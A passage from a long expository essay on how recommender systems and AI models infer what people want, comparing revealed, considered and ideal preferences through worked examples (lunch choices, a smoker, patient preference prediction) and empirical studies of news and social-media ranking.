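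The simulated users rarely chose the same films as the people they represented. Even in the best combination, a simulated user and the real person had a film in common in only 4.2% of user-months. The simulated users matched people's mix of genres much better, scoring up to 0.873 out of 1. But films recommended entirely at random could score 0.864, so a high score is very weak evidence that the simulation captured someone's tastes.

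Different choice rules also suited different people, and no rule was the best fit for more than 25.8% of users. Giving each person their own best-fitting rule raised the genre score slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender. However, the researchers had selected those rules using the same viewing records they were trying to match.

Realism is an awkward goal here because the real users never saw the simulated recommendations. If a recommender had found someone an excellent film they would otherwise have missed, the simulated user's choice of that film would have counted as a failure to match the person's real behaviour.

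### Benchmarks that ask for something new

Some recent benchmarks test whether language models can do more than repeat a person's past choices. For *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected social-media posts from 171 people and compiled a profile of each person's interests, which human annotators checked. The models then answered requests for recommendations, including some for "something a bit new" that would still suit the person.

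Judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5 on how well they used the interests in the profile, how concrete they were, and how naturally they read. For requests for something new, the relevant interests were mainly those in the last 90 days of posts. GPT-5.4 averaged about 2.5 for its use of interests. On this measure, suggesting a pottery class to someone who posts only about hiking and coffee would score 0, even if that person would love pottery. The benchmark therefore scores familiar suggestions higher even when the request is for something new. The people whose posts it used never tried or rated the suggestions.

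*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stop personalising when they should. It uses 200 simulated users built from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions. In the main feed-ranking task, a model ranks 16 posts and scores higher for placing the one the user will soon engage with near the top. This is the usual held-out test, and the models scored between 25% and 35%.

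In another task, the model must repeatedly recommend items around the same interest. After a few repetitions, it has to branch out into new topics that still suit the user. Good prediction didn't guarantee this ability. One set-up based on GPT-5.5 had the best feed-ranking score, 35.3%, but scored only 60.7% on the repetitive feed. Another set-up scored 29.8% on feed ranking and 84.7% on the repetitive feed.

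Jiang and colleagues also describe an "over-personalization tax", in which a model with better access to personal information uses it when it shouldn't, for example by mentioning a private illness in an unrelated answer. Replacing the full history with a written memory lowered GPT-5.5's score for holding back from about 75% to 71%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from about 57% to 70%.

These tasks catch faults that a held-out test would miss, such as a feed that never changes topic. But the researchers decided when the user had seen enough of a topic and which new topics would suit them. Nobody can ask the users whether they agree, because each one is a composite based on the records of about ten similar people.

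### Judging a preference model by what it selects

A better way to test a preference model is to let it select something and then measure the quality of what it selected. *SocialPersona* includes a version of this test, in which models first wrote a profile of each person and then made recommendations from it. In 16 of 18 comparisons, people whose profiles were more accurate also got higher-scoring recommendations, although only six of these correlations were statistically significant. The link is also partly a product of the scoring, because *SocialPersona* scored both the profile and the recommendations against the same list of interests. If someone would love pottery but had never tried it, a model that missed this would lose no points at either stage.

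Research on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, provides stronger tests because researchers often know the true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned reward models to train new systems from scratch and found cases where this failed. A reward model can work well for the system that learned alongside it, because that system's behaviour helped determine the model's training data, but misjudge the behaviour that a new system tries.

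The result can also depend on how hard the system optimises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that true performance often rises and then falls as optimisation increases, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment with language models. A test of Nadia's app should therefore let the model choose from menus as large as those it will search in practice, since the optimiser's curse may do much more harm with 10,000 dishes than with three.

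For lunch, there is no true reward to look up. Somebody has to eat the dishes that the model selects.

### Randomise, try and ask later

The most reliable test is to choose the recommendation at random, let Nadia try it, and ask for her judgement afterwards. Each workday, the app could recommend, with equal probability, either the new model's top choice, which may be a dish she has never eaten, or the dish she would most likely have ordered anyway. Because the choice is random, her mood, the weather and her meetings will be similar on average on both kinds of day, even if the app doesn't record them.

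Suppose that during the test the app recommends a new dish at 50 lunches and a familiar one at 50 others. Nadia's ratings average 6.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second. She accepts the new dish only 60% of the time and otherwise orders something familiar, but a fair comparison still includes all 50 lunches in the first group. If the developer counted only the lunches when she accepted, the new dishes might look good just because she tries them when she is in a good mood.

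The 0.9-point difference measures the benefit of the recommendation. If the recommendation affects her rating only by getting her to eat the new dish, the benefit of each new dish she eats is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5 points.

Even this simple test takes about five months. If Nadia's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.4, so a gain of 0.9 is barely distinguishable from chance. Testing 1,000 customers for one lunch each would reduce the standard error to about 0.13. However, that would show whether the model helps customers on average, and a model that does could still make Nadia's lunches worse.

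The app has to ask for a rating after every lunch, because ratings given only when Nadia is pleased are not a random sample. It should also avoid labelling the new dishes as new, since the label could affect her ratings. One tasting may not be enough to judge a dish that she would learn to like or would soon tire of.

Choosing lunches at random is acceptable because the main risk is an occasional bad meal. A court can't release defendants at random, so the bail researchers relied on differences between strict and lenient judges.

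The developer also has to decide when to ask Nadia for her ratings. She may prefer the burger while eating it, the salad at three o'clock, and the soup when she looks back on the week. If the developer chooses which ratings to count after seeing them, they can make almost any model look like an improvement.

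## What it means for a person to endorse a choice

Asking Nadia for ratings doesn't settle which of her judgements should count when they conflict. Philosophers and economists have proposed several answers, which differ most clearly over people who regularly do things they would rather not do.

Suppose Omar, a colleague of Nadia's, uses the same app for groceries. He ordered cigarettes on 27 of the past 30 evenings and nicotine gum on the other three. He says he would rather not smoke, and when he orders in the morning for that evening, he always picks gum. A model trained on his evening orders would give cigarettes a 90% chance and list them first.

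### The smoker's real interest

Under revealed preference, the traditional standard in economics, people prefer what they choose. By this standard, if Omar buys cigarettes rather than gum, cigarettes are better for him, whatever he says about them. The standard is appealing because nobody else gets to overrule him. But his morning orders are also choices, and they reveal a preference for gum over cigarettes.

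The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s that a person's good is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. The second "want" is needed because the informed version's own desires may not suit the actual person. An informed Omar who vividly understood what both lung disease and a year without cigarettes are like might have no cravings, and so no use for nicotine gum. But he would know that the actual Omar does have cravings, and might want him to buy gum rather than stop overnight.

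David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could hold all the relevant knowledge. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, and living one can change how the other feels. Someone who hasn't smoked for years may no longer remember how much a cigarette relieves a craving. Sobel doubted that the comparison would be trustworthy even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it before the next, and recovered all the memories at the end. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing so much information could change the adviser's character, and Omar could then reasonably ask why someone so unlike him should decide what is good for him.

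Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account uses only the desires Omar already has. Omar wants a cigarette and also wants to abstain. He also has a second-order desire, which is a desire about his desires. He wants the wish to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called someone like this an unwilling addict. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it. Both could place identical evening orders, so an imitation model would treat them identically, although listing gum first would help the unwilling addict and annoy the willing one.

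Gary Watson replied that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Omar may wish he didn't want cigarettes only because his colleagues disapprove of smoking. If he has to endorse that wish as well, he needs a third-order desire, and so on without end.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

An economist could also keep choice as the standard but ignore the choices that conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options on offer from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the setting that may affect a choice but that the analyst doesn't count as making an option better or worse, such as the time of choosing or the order on a screen. They then define a ranking, P*:

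x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

This has to hold under every ancillary condition. Suppose Omar makes these choices about what to have in the evening:

| When he chooses | Options | What he chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | Gum or a $10 pack | Gum |
| Evening | Gum or a $10 pack | Usually the $10 pack |
| Either | The same pack at $10 or $12 | Always the $10 pack |

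The cheaper pack ranks above the dearer one. Gum and cigarettes remain unranked, because he has chosen each when the other was available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle, even when a person's choices do. Suppose someone picks soup over salad, salad over a burger, and a burger over soup, but picks soup when all three are on offer. P* then ranks soup above salad and salad above the burger, but leaves soup and the burger unranked. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking that distinguishes between more options than P* does must sometimes overrule a choice.

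This caution makes P* almost useless for a noisy choice record. In the logit choice model, every option has some chance of being chosen, so over enough lunches Nadia will sometimes pick nearly every dish over every other, and P* will rank none of them. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* approaches the ordinary ranking as people's choices get closer to the best available option, but their result requires every choice to be nearly as good as the best, without even an occasional bad mistake.

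To get a more useful ranking, the analyst has to exclude some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those made when the person misunderstood the options or processed information about them badly. They define a mistake as a choice made under those conditions that contradicts what the person chooses when they understand the options and process the information well. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left.

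Addiction may also qualify. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the system that learns which cues predict rewards, and makes it malfunction around cues associated with the drug. If the sight of a lighter has this effect on Omar, the app should exclude his evening orders and keep the ones he makes in advance, and it would then rank gum above cigarettes.

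The case for excluding the evening orders depends on that evidence about the brain. Without it, someone could argue that Omar appreciates a cigarette properly only when he is about to smoke it, and that his morning orders are the ones to exclude. Asking him which order he wants the app to follow doesn't help, because he has to answer at a particular time. If he answers in the morning, he is again choosing well before he would smoke.

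### Error as the gap from a considered choice

Ludwig and colleagues define the error in a decision as

e(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

X stands for the features of the person and the situation, and D(X) is what the person actually chooses. D*(X) is the considered choice, which the person would make after careful thought, with a full understanding of the context and all the information they could feasibly have at the time. If Omar smokes 15 cigarettes a day but would smoke none on reflection, his error, D(X) − D*(X), is +15.

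They call D* "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements. D* doesn't require knowledge of the future, so if Nadia orders soup after careful thought and the soup makes her ill, her error is still zero. She doesn't have to do the thinking herself either, as long as she ends up with the option it would have led her to.

Different approaches make different assumptions about e in the formula. Those who rely on revealed preference assume that e is zero, or close enough to zero that nobody should interfere. Those who design nudges, such as enrolling workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, assume that e has the same sign for everyone, or at least that most people err in a known direction. Recommender systems suggest what similar people would have chosen, and their designers implicitly assume that e averages zero once the system has accounted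 for the features of the person and the choice.

Suppose three workers look identical to an employer's software, and each saves 3% of their salary:

| Worker | Saves now | Considered choice | Error now | Error if a nudge moves everyone to 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, who has no debts | 3% | 6% | −3 | 0 |
| Ben, who already has a large pension | 3% | 3% | 0 | +3 |
| Carla, who is behind on her rent | 3% | 0% | +3 | +6 |

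The errors average zero, as the recommender assumes, so it would recommend 3% to everyone, which is right only for Ben. Ana and Carla would each repeat their own mistake every month, and more months of data wouldn't reveal it. The nudge corrects Ana's error but creates one for Ben and doubles Carla's.

Real workers' considered choices seem to vary this much. Ludwig and colleagues cite a savings programme in which workers discussed their goals with a financial consultant. Of those who did, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% arranged to start with their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase.

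The recommender's assumption is plainly wrong for Omar. Many smokers wish they smoked less and few wish they smoked more, so their errors don't average out to zero. The nudger's assumption is much more likely to hold, though it fails for a willing smoker who knows the risks.

### Testing whether a choice is stable

This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes D*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a partial test based on the idea that a considered choice should be hard to change. A developer would give a small random sample of users more information, other suggestions and different framings of the decision. If a user's choice stays the same, the developer might treat it as the considered one.

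A well-known experiment on sunk costs shows the kind of instability the test could detect. Researchers asked students to imagine running a company that had spent most of a $10 million budget developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better, cheaper one. Asked whether to spend the rest, 85% said yes. When the question didn't mention the money already spent, most said no. The change shows that at least one answer is flawed, but we need a theory of good decisions to show that the second is better.

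A choice can also be stable without being considered. During a craving, Omar may order cigarettes no matter how the app words the health warning. In the morning, he may order gum, again regardless of the wording. Both choices pass the test if the developer varies only the wording, but fail if the developer also varies the time of day.

Suppose 60% of users have made a considered choice, and 90% of them stick to it when tested. The other 40% are acting on habit, and half of them also stick to their choice. Then 74% of users pass the test (0.54 + 0.20), and only 73% of those who pass have made a considered choice (0.54 / 0.74). The test raises the developer's confidence from 60% to 73%, which is useful but a weak basis for a recommender.

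A strict version would have the opposite problem, because very few people would pass. Most people in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study changed at least one answer even when they saw the same comparisons again.

Ludwig and colleagues call the test imperfect and suggest supplementing it with knowledge of particular biases. People tend to expect a run of similar results to end, for instance, so a doctor's diagnosis is probably closer to reflective equilibrium after a mixture of positive and negative cases than after a dozen positive ones. This again requires a model of people's errors, which can't be learned from their choices alone.

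### Whether a consistent person lies underneath

This assumes that a considered choice exists for the developer to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it often doesn't. They think economists who try to remove errors from people's choices model each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's mistakes, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form consistent preferences.

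One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and stated the lowest price they would sell it for, and the median was $7.12. Others chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct figure.

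Better reasoning might not give a person an overall preference either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but no rule of logic determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. If he has no overall preference, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominently displayed, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

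In that case, neither D* nor e has a single value. A developer could still construct a consistent set of preferences for Joe, since software often needs one. Infante and colleagues accept this as "regularisation", provided nobody claims to have discovered what Joe really wanted.

*The Econ Within or the Econ Above* defends the opposing view by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. It argues that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly, because the correction can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This helps with the psychological objection, but several different corrections could make Joe's attitudes fit together, and he might not care which one the developer picks.

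The critique is much weaker for Omar than for Joe. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two conflicting systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They also accept that buying the same electricity on a more expensive tariff is an obvious mistake. Their objection applies mainly to everyday choices like Nadia's lunch, where the reasons on each side are closely balanced and nothing in her behaviour shows that she is struggling against herself.

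They also warn that calling a choice a mistake can disguise paternalism. A parent who limits a toddler's chocolate openly overrides what the child wants, while a developer who replaces Nadia's burger with a salad can claim to be giving her what she "really" wants. That sounds more respectful, but the developer may also be overriding what she wants. People who know that their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices.

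However, an app that copies her past choices isn't neutral. It has to put something at the top of the screen, and if position affects what she picks, putting her usual choice there helps to preserve her habits. The app can suggest a change less intrusively by listing the salad, explaining why, and keeping the burger easy to select. An agent that orders the salad without asking needs a much stronger justification.

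### When reproducing the person is the aim

Sometimes the only goal is to decide as a particular person would have. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who has severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the nutrition to continue.

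Doctors and families in many countries follow the standard of substituted judgment in such cases. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to, and an ethical claim, that others should decide the same way. A systematic review found that relatives mispredicted patients' preferences in about a third of cases, and Earp and colleagues report that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

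In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed an algorithm that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and gender. Critics objected that treating S as a typical young woman fails to respect her as an individual. Earp and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on her emails, health records, past treatment decisions and, if she had provided them, answers to hypothetical medical questions. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved. Ideally, she would have given permission beforehand. In most cases, her family would use the prediction as one piece of evidence.

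Another objection is that a language model can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors would take his report seriously even if he didn't understand why.

The accuracy of such a model is harder to establish. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that a preliminary prototype reached up to 70.6% accuracy, which is about equal to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. The prototype's developers include Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the proposal because a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. The digital twins' tendency to stay close to the typical answer supports that concern.

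No test can fully confirm a prediction about S. She can't answer now, and if her doctors withdraw treatment she never will. If she recovers, the experience may have changed her views. Researchers can only compare predictions with what healthy people say they would want in imagined situations, which may differ from what they would choose in real ones.

Even substituted judgment can depart from a person's record. Suppose S once wrote that she would refuse a feeding tube because she believed, wrongly, that it would cause constant pain. A faithful imitation would repeat the refusal. But substituted judgment concerns what she would decide in her actual circumstances, which presumably includes knowing the facts about the tube. Correcting her belief seems consistent with respecting her, but changing her values, such as how much she cares about independence, would replace her judgment with someone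 else's.

One contributor has suggested that such a predictor might even help to justify overruling patients who can still decide, when their decision conflicts with their deeper commitments. This is very different from using a prediction for S, which doctors need because they can't ask her. A patient who can speak can explain an unusual decision or say that their commitments have changed.

### Choices that change the chooser

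Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, examines how much AI could help with different kinds of choice. He assumes that AI draws the correct conclusions whenever relevant data exist, so any limits he finds come from the choices rather than the technology.

In an easy choice, such as most of Nadia's decisions about lunch, a person could in principle rank the options by expected value. AI can help by finding options faster or predicting outcomes more accurately.

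In a hard choice, neither option is better, but they aren't equal either, because they offer different kinds of value. Villiger's example is choosing between becoming a doctor, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue truth. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he argues that people can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it. A record of choices would misrepresent this, because someone who commits to tennis in a hard choice between tennis and football leaves the same record as someone who always preferred tennis. A model trained on that record would keep recommending tennis, even though the person could reasonably have committed to football.

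The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a more difficult kind of choice, which she calls transformative. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to have a child. Paul argues that Nadia can't know what being a parent will be like for her until she becomes one, so she can't work out its expected value beforehand. Parenthood may also change what she values. She might now dread giving up her evenings out and later be glad to stay at home.

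Suppose for the moment that a model could predict all of this. By her current values, life with a child scores 3 and life without one scores 6. If she has a child, her new values will give that life a 9, while if she doesn't, her values and the 6 stay the same. Let w be the weight she gives to the values she would have later. Having a child is then worth

3 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 3 + 6w

This exceeds 6 only if w is more than 0.5. Villiger points out that the right weight is an ethical question, which better prediction can't answer. Under Ludwig and colleagues' definition, w is in effect zero, because a later change in preferences doesn't turn a considered choice into an error. That makes a decision easier to judge when it is made, but it gives no weight to what the person will prefer when living with the result.

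The scores are also hard to obtain. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so learning that another parent gives parenthood a 9 is like learning that it is 20 degrees outside without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. To convert the other parent's numbers into Nadia's, a model would need two outcomes whose values on both scales were known, and Villiger doubts that such fixed points exist. Ratings from "extremely disliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently.

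He also doesn't think a personalised predictor would solve the problem. It could count the baby videos Nadia watches and read what she has written about children. To turn this into a prediction about parenthood, it would need a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more. That generalisation comes from other people's experience, so the prediction describes people like Nadia rather than her own experience of being a parent. A generalisation based only on her own past would have to come from choices that weren't transformative, so it might not apply to this one.

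This argument sets a high standard. Nadia could sensibly consider how parenthood turned out for people like her, just as patients consider other patients' survival rates. Such evidence can inform her decision even if it can't show her what her own life would be like.

Asking her later whether she is glad doesn't settle the matter either. Parents who endorse having had a child judge by values that parenthood helped to form, and she might have been equally glad of her freedom if she hadn't had one. Recommenders can produce a milder version of this effect. Villiger notes that a system can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to match its predictions, since people tend to grow fonder of what they see repeatedly. If Nadia's app shows her burgers for a year and she then says she loves them, she may be sincere, but she might have said the same about the soup if the app had shown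 her that instead.

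## Systems that aim at endorsed choices, and what trials found

A developer who wants the app to help Omar smoke less needs information that his evening orders don't contain, and the simplest way to get it is to ask him. Early recommender systems relied heavily on what people reported, usually through ratings. Developers have since moved towards using clicks and purchases, which usually lead to recommendations that more people act on.

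Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that this shift has gone too far. They see two possible explanations when someone says one thing and does another. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide, or they may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on past choices will reinforce it. They cite a talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, who pointed out that the company's main measure, whether people watch, doesn't distinguish between getting value from the service and being addicted to it.

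### Predicting what people ideally want

The largest trial of the alternative used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts that linked to articles. For each one, people rated how likely they were to read it now, how likely they were to save it for later, how much they actually wanted to read it, and how much they would ideally want to read it.

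The researchers then trained two sets of models, both of which took as input a person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings for 42 articles. One set predicted how much the person actually wanted to read each of the other ten articles, and the other predicted how much the person ideally wanted to. A new user doesn't have to state any ideals, because the models infer them from what other people with similar ratings said.

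In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts, and the researchers recommended each person one of the remaining ten articles. They randomly assigned each person to get the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or one picked at random. People rated the recommendation, then chose between reading that article and letting the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone then read the recommended article, regardless of their choice, and answered more questions.

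Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat random ones on every measure. To compare them with each other, Khambatta and colleagues looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Ratings are out of 7:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
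| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The models trained on ideals were more likely to recommend personal finance tips and less likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed their recommendations less but felt better off for having read them. Ten of the 11 predictions the researchers registered in advance came true.

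These results are people's own reports about one article, collected in one session. Nobody checked whether the finance tips improved anyone's finances, or whether people still valued the article a week later. People said what they would pay but did not actually pay it, and in a pilot study almost half of the participants said $0. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, so the effects would probably be smaller in an ordinary news feed.

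The fall in clicks also matters because the researchers had everyone read the article, so the ratings include people who would have skipped it. If an unread article does nothing and a rating of 1 means reading brought no benefit, the average benefit per recommendation is 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for ideal preferences and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for actual ones. On these rough assumptions, almost the whole advantage of ideal preferences disappears once people are free to ignore the recommendation.

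Another worry is that people's stated ideals describe what they think they ought to want. The training data give this some support. Compared with choosing the article that had the highest average rating, personalisation raised the actual-preference rating by 6.6 points out of 100 but the ideal-preference rating by only 3.2. People's ideals may therefore be more alike than their actual preferences, as one would expect if many people were reporting a shared idea of what is worth reading.

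Khambatta and colleagues can reasonably reply that people felt better off afterwards, which shows that they meant the ideals they stated. But someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions may also think they ought to feel better off for it. A more convincing test would measure whether people kept choosing the ideal-based service for several months, preferably with their own money.

### Competing with the alternatives

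A good recommendation doesn't help someone who ignores it. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build this problem into a recommender. Each option has an enrichment value, which measures how much good it does the person, and a temptation value, which measures its immediate pull. People choose the option with the highest

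choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight a person gives to enrichment when choosing. The app's aim is to maximise the enrichment of what people end up choosing, including options that the app doesn't offer.

Suppose λ is 0.25 for Nadia at four o'clock. The app can show her an apple (enrichment 8, temptation 2), a bag of nuts (6 and 6) or chips (2 and 9). On half of her afternoons, the alternative is a chocolate bar from the vending machine (1 and 7), which has a choice score of 5.5. On the other half, it is a walk with a colleague (9 and 4), which scores 5.25.

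| What the app shows | Highest choice score shown | Enrichment on chocolate days | Enrichment on walk days | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 3.5 | 1 (she buys the chocolate) | 9 (she takes the walk) | 5 |
| Nuts | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chips | 7.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nuts and chips | 7.25 | 2 (she picks the chips) | 2 (she picks the chips) | 2 |

An app that imitates her choices would show the chips, and one that ranks by enrichment would show the apple. The nuts are the best option because they are tempting enough for her to choose over the chocolate and are much better for her. Adding chips to the screen leaves her worse off, although an extra option does no harm in a standard recommender. If the walk were available on 80% of afternoons, the apple would average 7.4 and beat the nuts, but mainly by sending her outside, and the app could do equally well by showing nothing.

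Anwar and colleagues prove that picking the best single item in each round is the best strategy overall, provided the platform has full information except about which alternative is available that day. Real platforms have much less information, so the researchers estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing people's choices with their ratings. They assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating an item than when choosing one, which is an error model of the kind Christiano described. If Nadia loves chips but rates them badly out of guilt, the app will underestimate how much they enrich her.

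The recommender beat every alternative in simulations with 1,000 artificial users, even when it had to estimate their preferences from data. Where the platform's items were better than what people would otherwise do, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment alone, because it kept people away from worse options. The next test used real film ratings from MovieLens. Those data don't record which films were recommended to people, so the researchers simulated the recommendations, estimated each film's temptation from the result, and tested the recommender in a simulation built from the same estimates. The tests therefore show that the method works if the theory is right, but provide little evidence that the theory describes real viewers.

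A system can learn from choices between menus, such as Nadia's morning decision about which snacks the app will show, without relying on ratings, but it may need to ask many questions. Milli's doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), shows that for someone who foresees temptation, the number of comparisons needed grows with n² log n for n items, or n log n for an approximate answer. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, 20 snacks would take about 1,700 comparisons for an exact answer and 86 for an approximate one, which is still a lot for a snack app.

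### Surveys on large platforms

When large platforms survey users, they mostly ask about single items, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence on this practice from a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys.

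A platform typically ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, so it can train a model to predict survey answers and add that prediction to the sum. Suppose Nadia's app estimates a 30% chance that she will click on a cooking video and a 20% chance that she would call it worth her time. For a written recipe, the estimates are 20% and 60%. Ranking by clicks alone puts the video first. If the app adds half of the survey prediction to the click prediction, the video scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and the recipe scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the recipe ranks first.

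Platforms can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority produces most of the clicks and comments. But predicting everyone else's survey answers is difficult. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, similar to that of the digital twins in the mega-study. Buttons such as "see less like this" give more direct information, but few people use them.

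Milli's thesis describes a way to use these rare signals to interpret more common ones. Milli takes a click on "don't show me this" as strong evidence that the person doesn't value a post, then uses those clicks to infer what likes, replies and other common behaviours imply about what the person values. Milli applied the method to data from millions of Twitter users, but checked only qualitatively whether the resulting scores captured what people value.

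Cunningham and colleagues report that adding survey predictions can make people more likely to keep using a platform, and so can adding measures of a post's quality. The effects of quality measures can take a long time to appear:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and then rose, relative to a comparison group, after three months |
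| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would probably have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to adopt its own, and both decisions would have looked wrong later.

Continued use is still a weak sign of endorsement, since some visits are habitual. Cunningham and colleagues also found that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for typical experiments to detect. The survey evidence therefore shows that platforms can give more weight to what people say without losing users, but it doesn't yet show that doing so improves people's lives.

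### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far engagement ranking departs from what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Each person then saw both sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

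Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). These expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and across all topics the algorithm's selection was more partisan and more hostile to political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. So engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, where anger attracts attention.

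The researchers then built a third timeline by ranking the same 20 or so tweets on people's answers. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's timeline, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

People may sincerely want a feed like that, so the system hasn't necessarily failed to identify their preferences. Agan and colleagues suggested that favouring one's own group is largely automatic and that slower choices would reduce it, but deliberate answers seem to increase it for political groups. Milli and colleagues largely removed the problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents. That rule reflects a judgement, not supplied by the users, about what is good for public debate.

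The third timeline used people's direct answers, but a real platform would have to predict most of them. It also drew on a tiny pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. A pool of millions might have included civil posts from the other side that people would have welcomed.

A later study suggests that platforms could get closer to people's values just by changing which behaviours they count. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.15).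 The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

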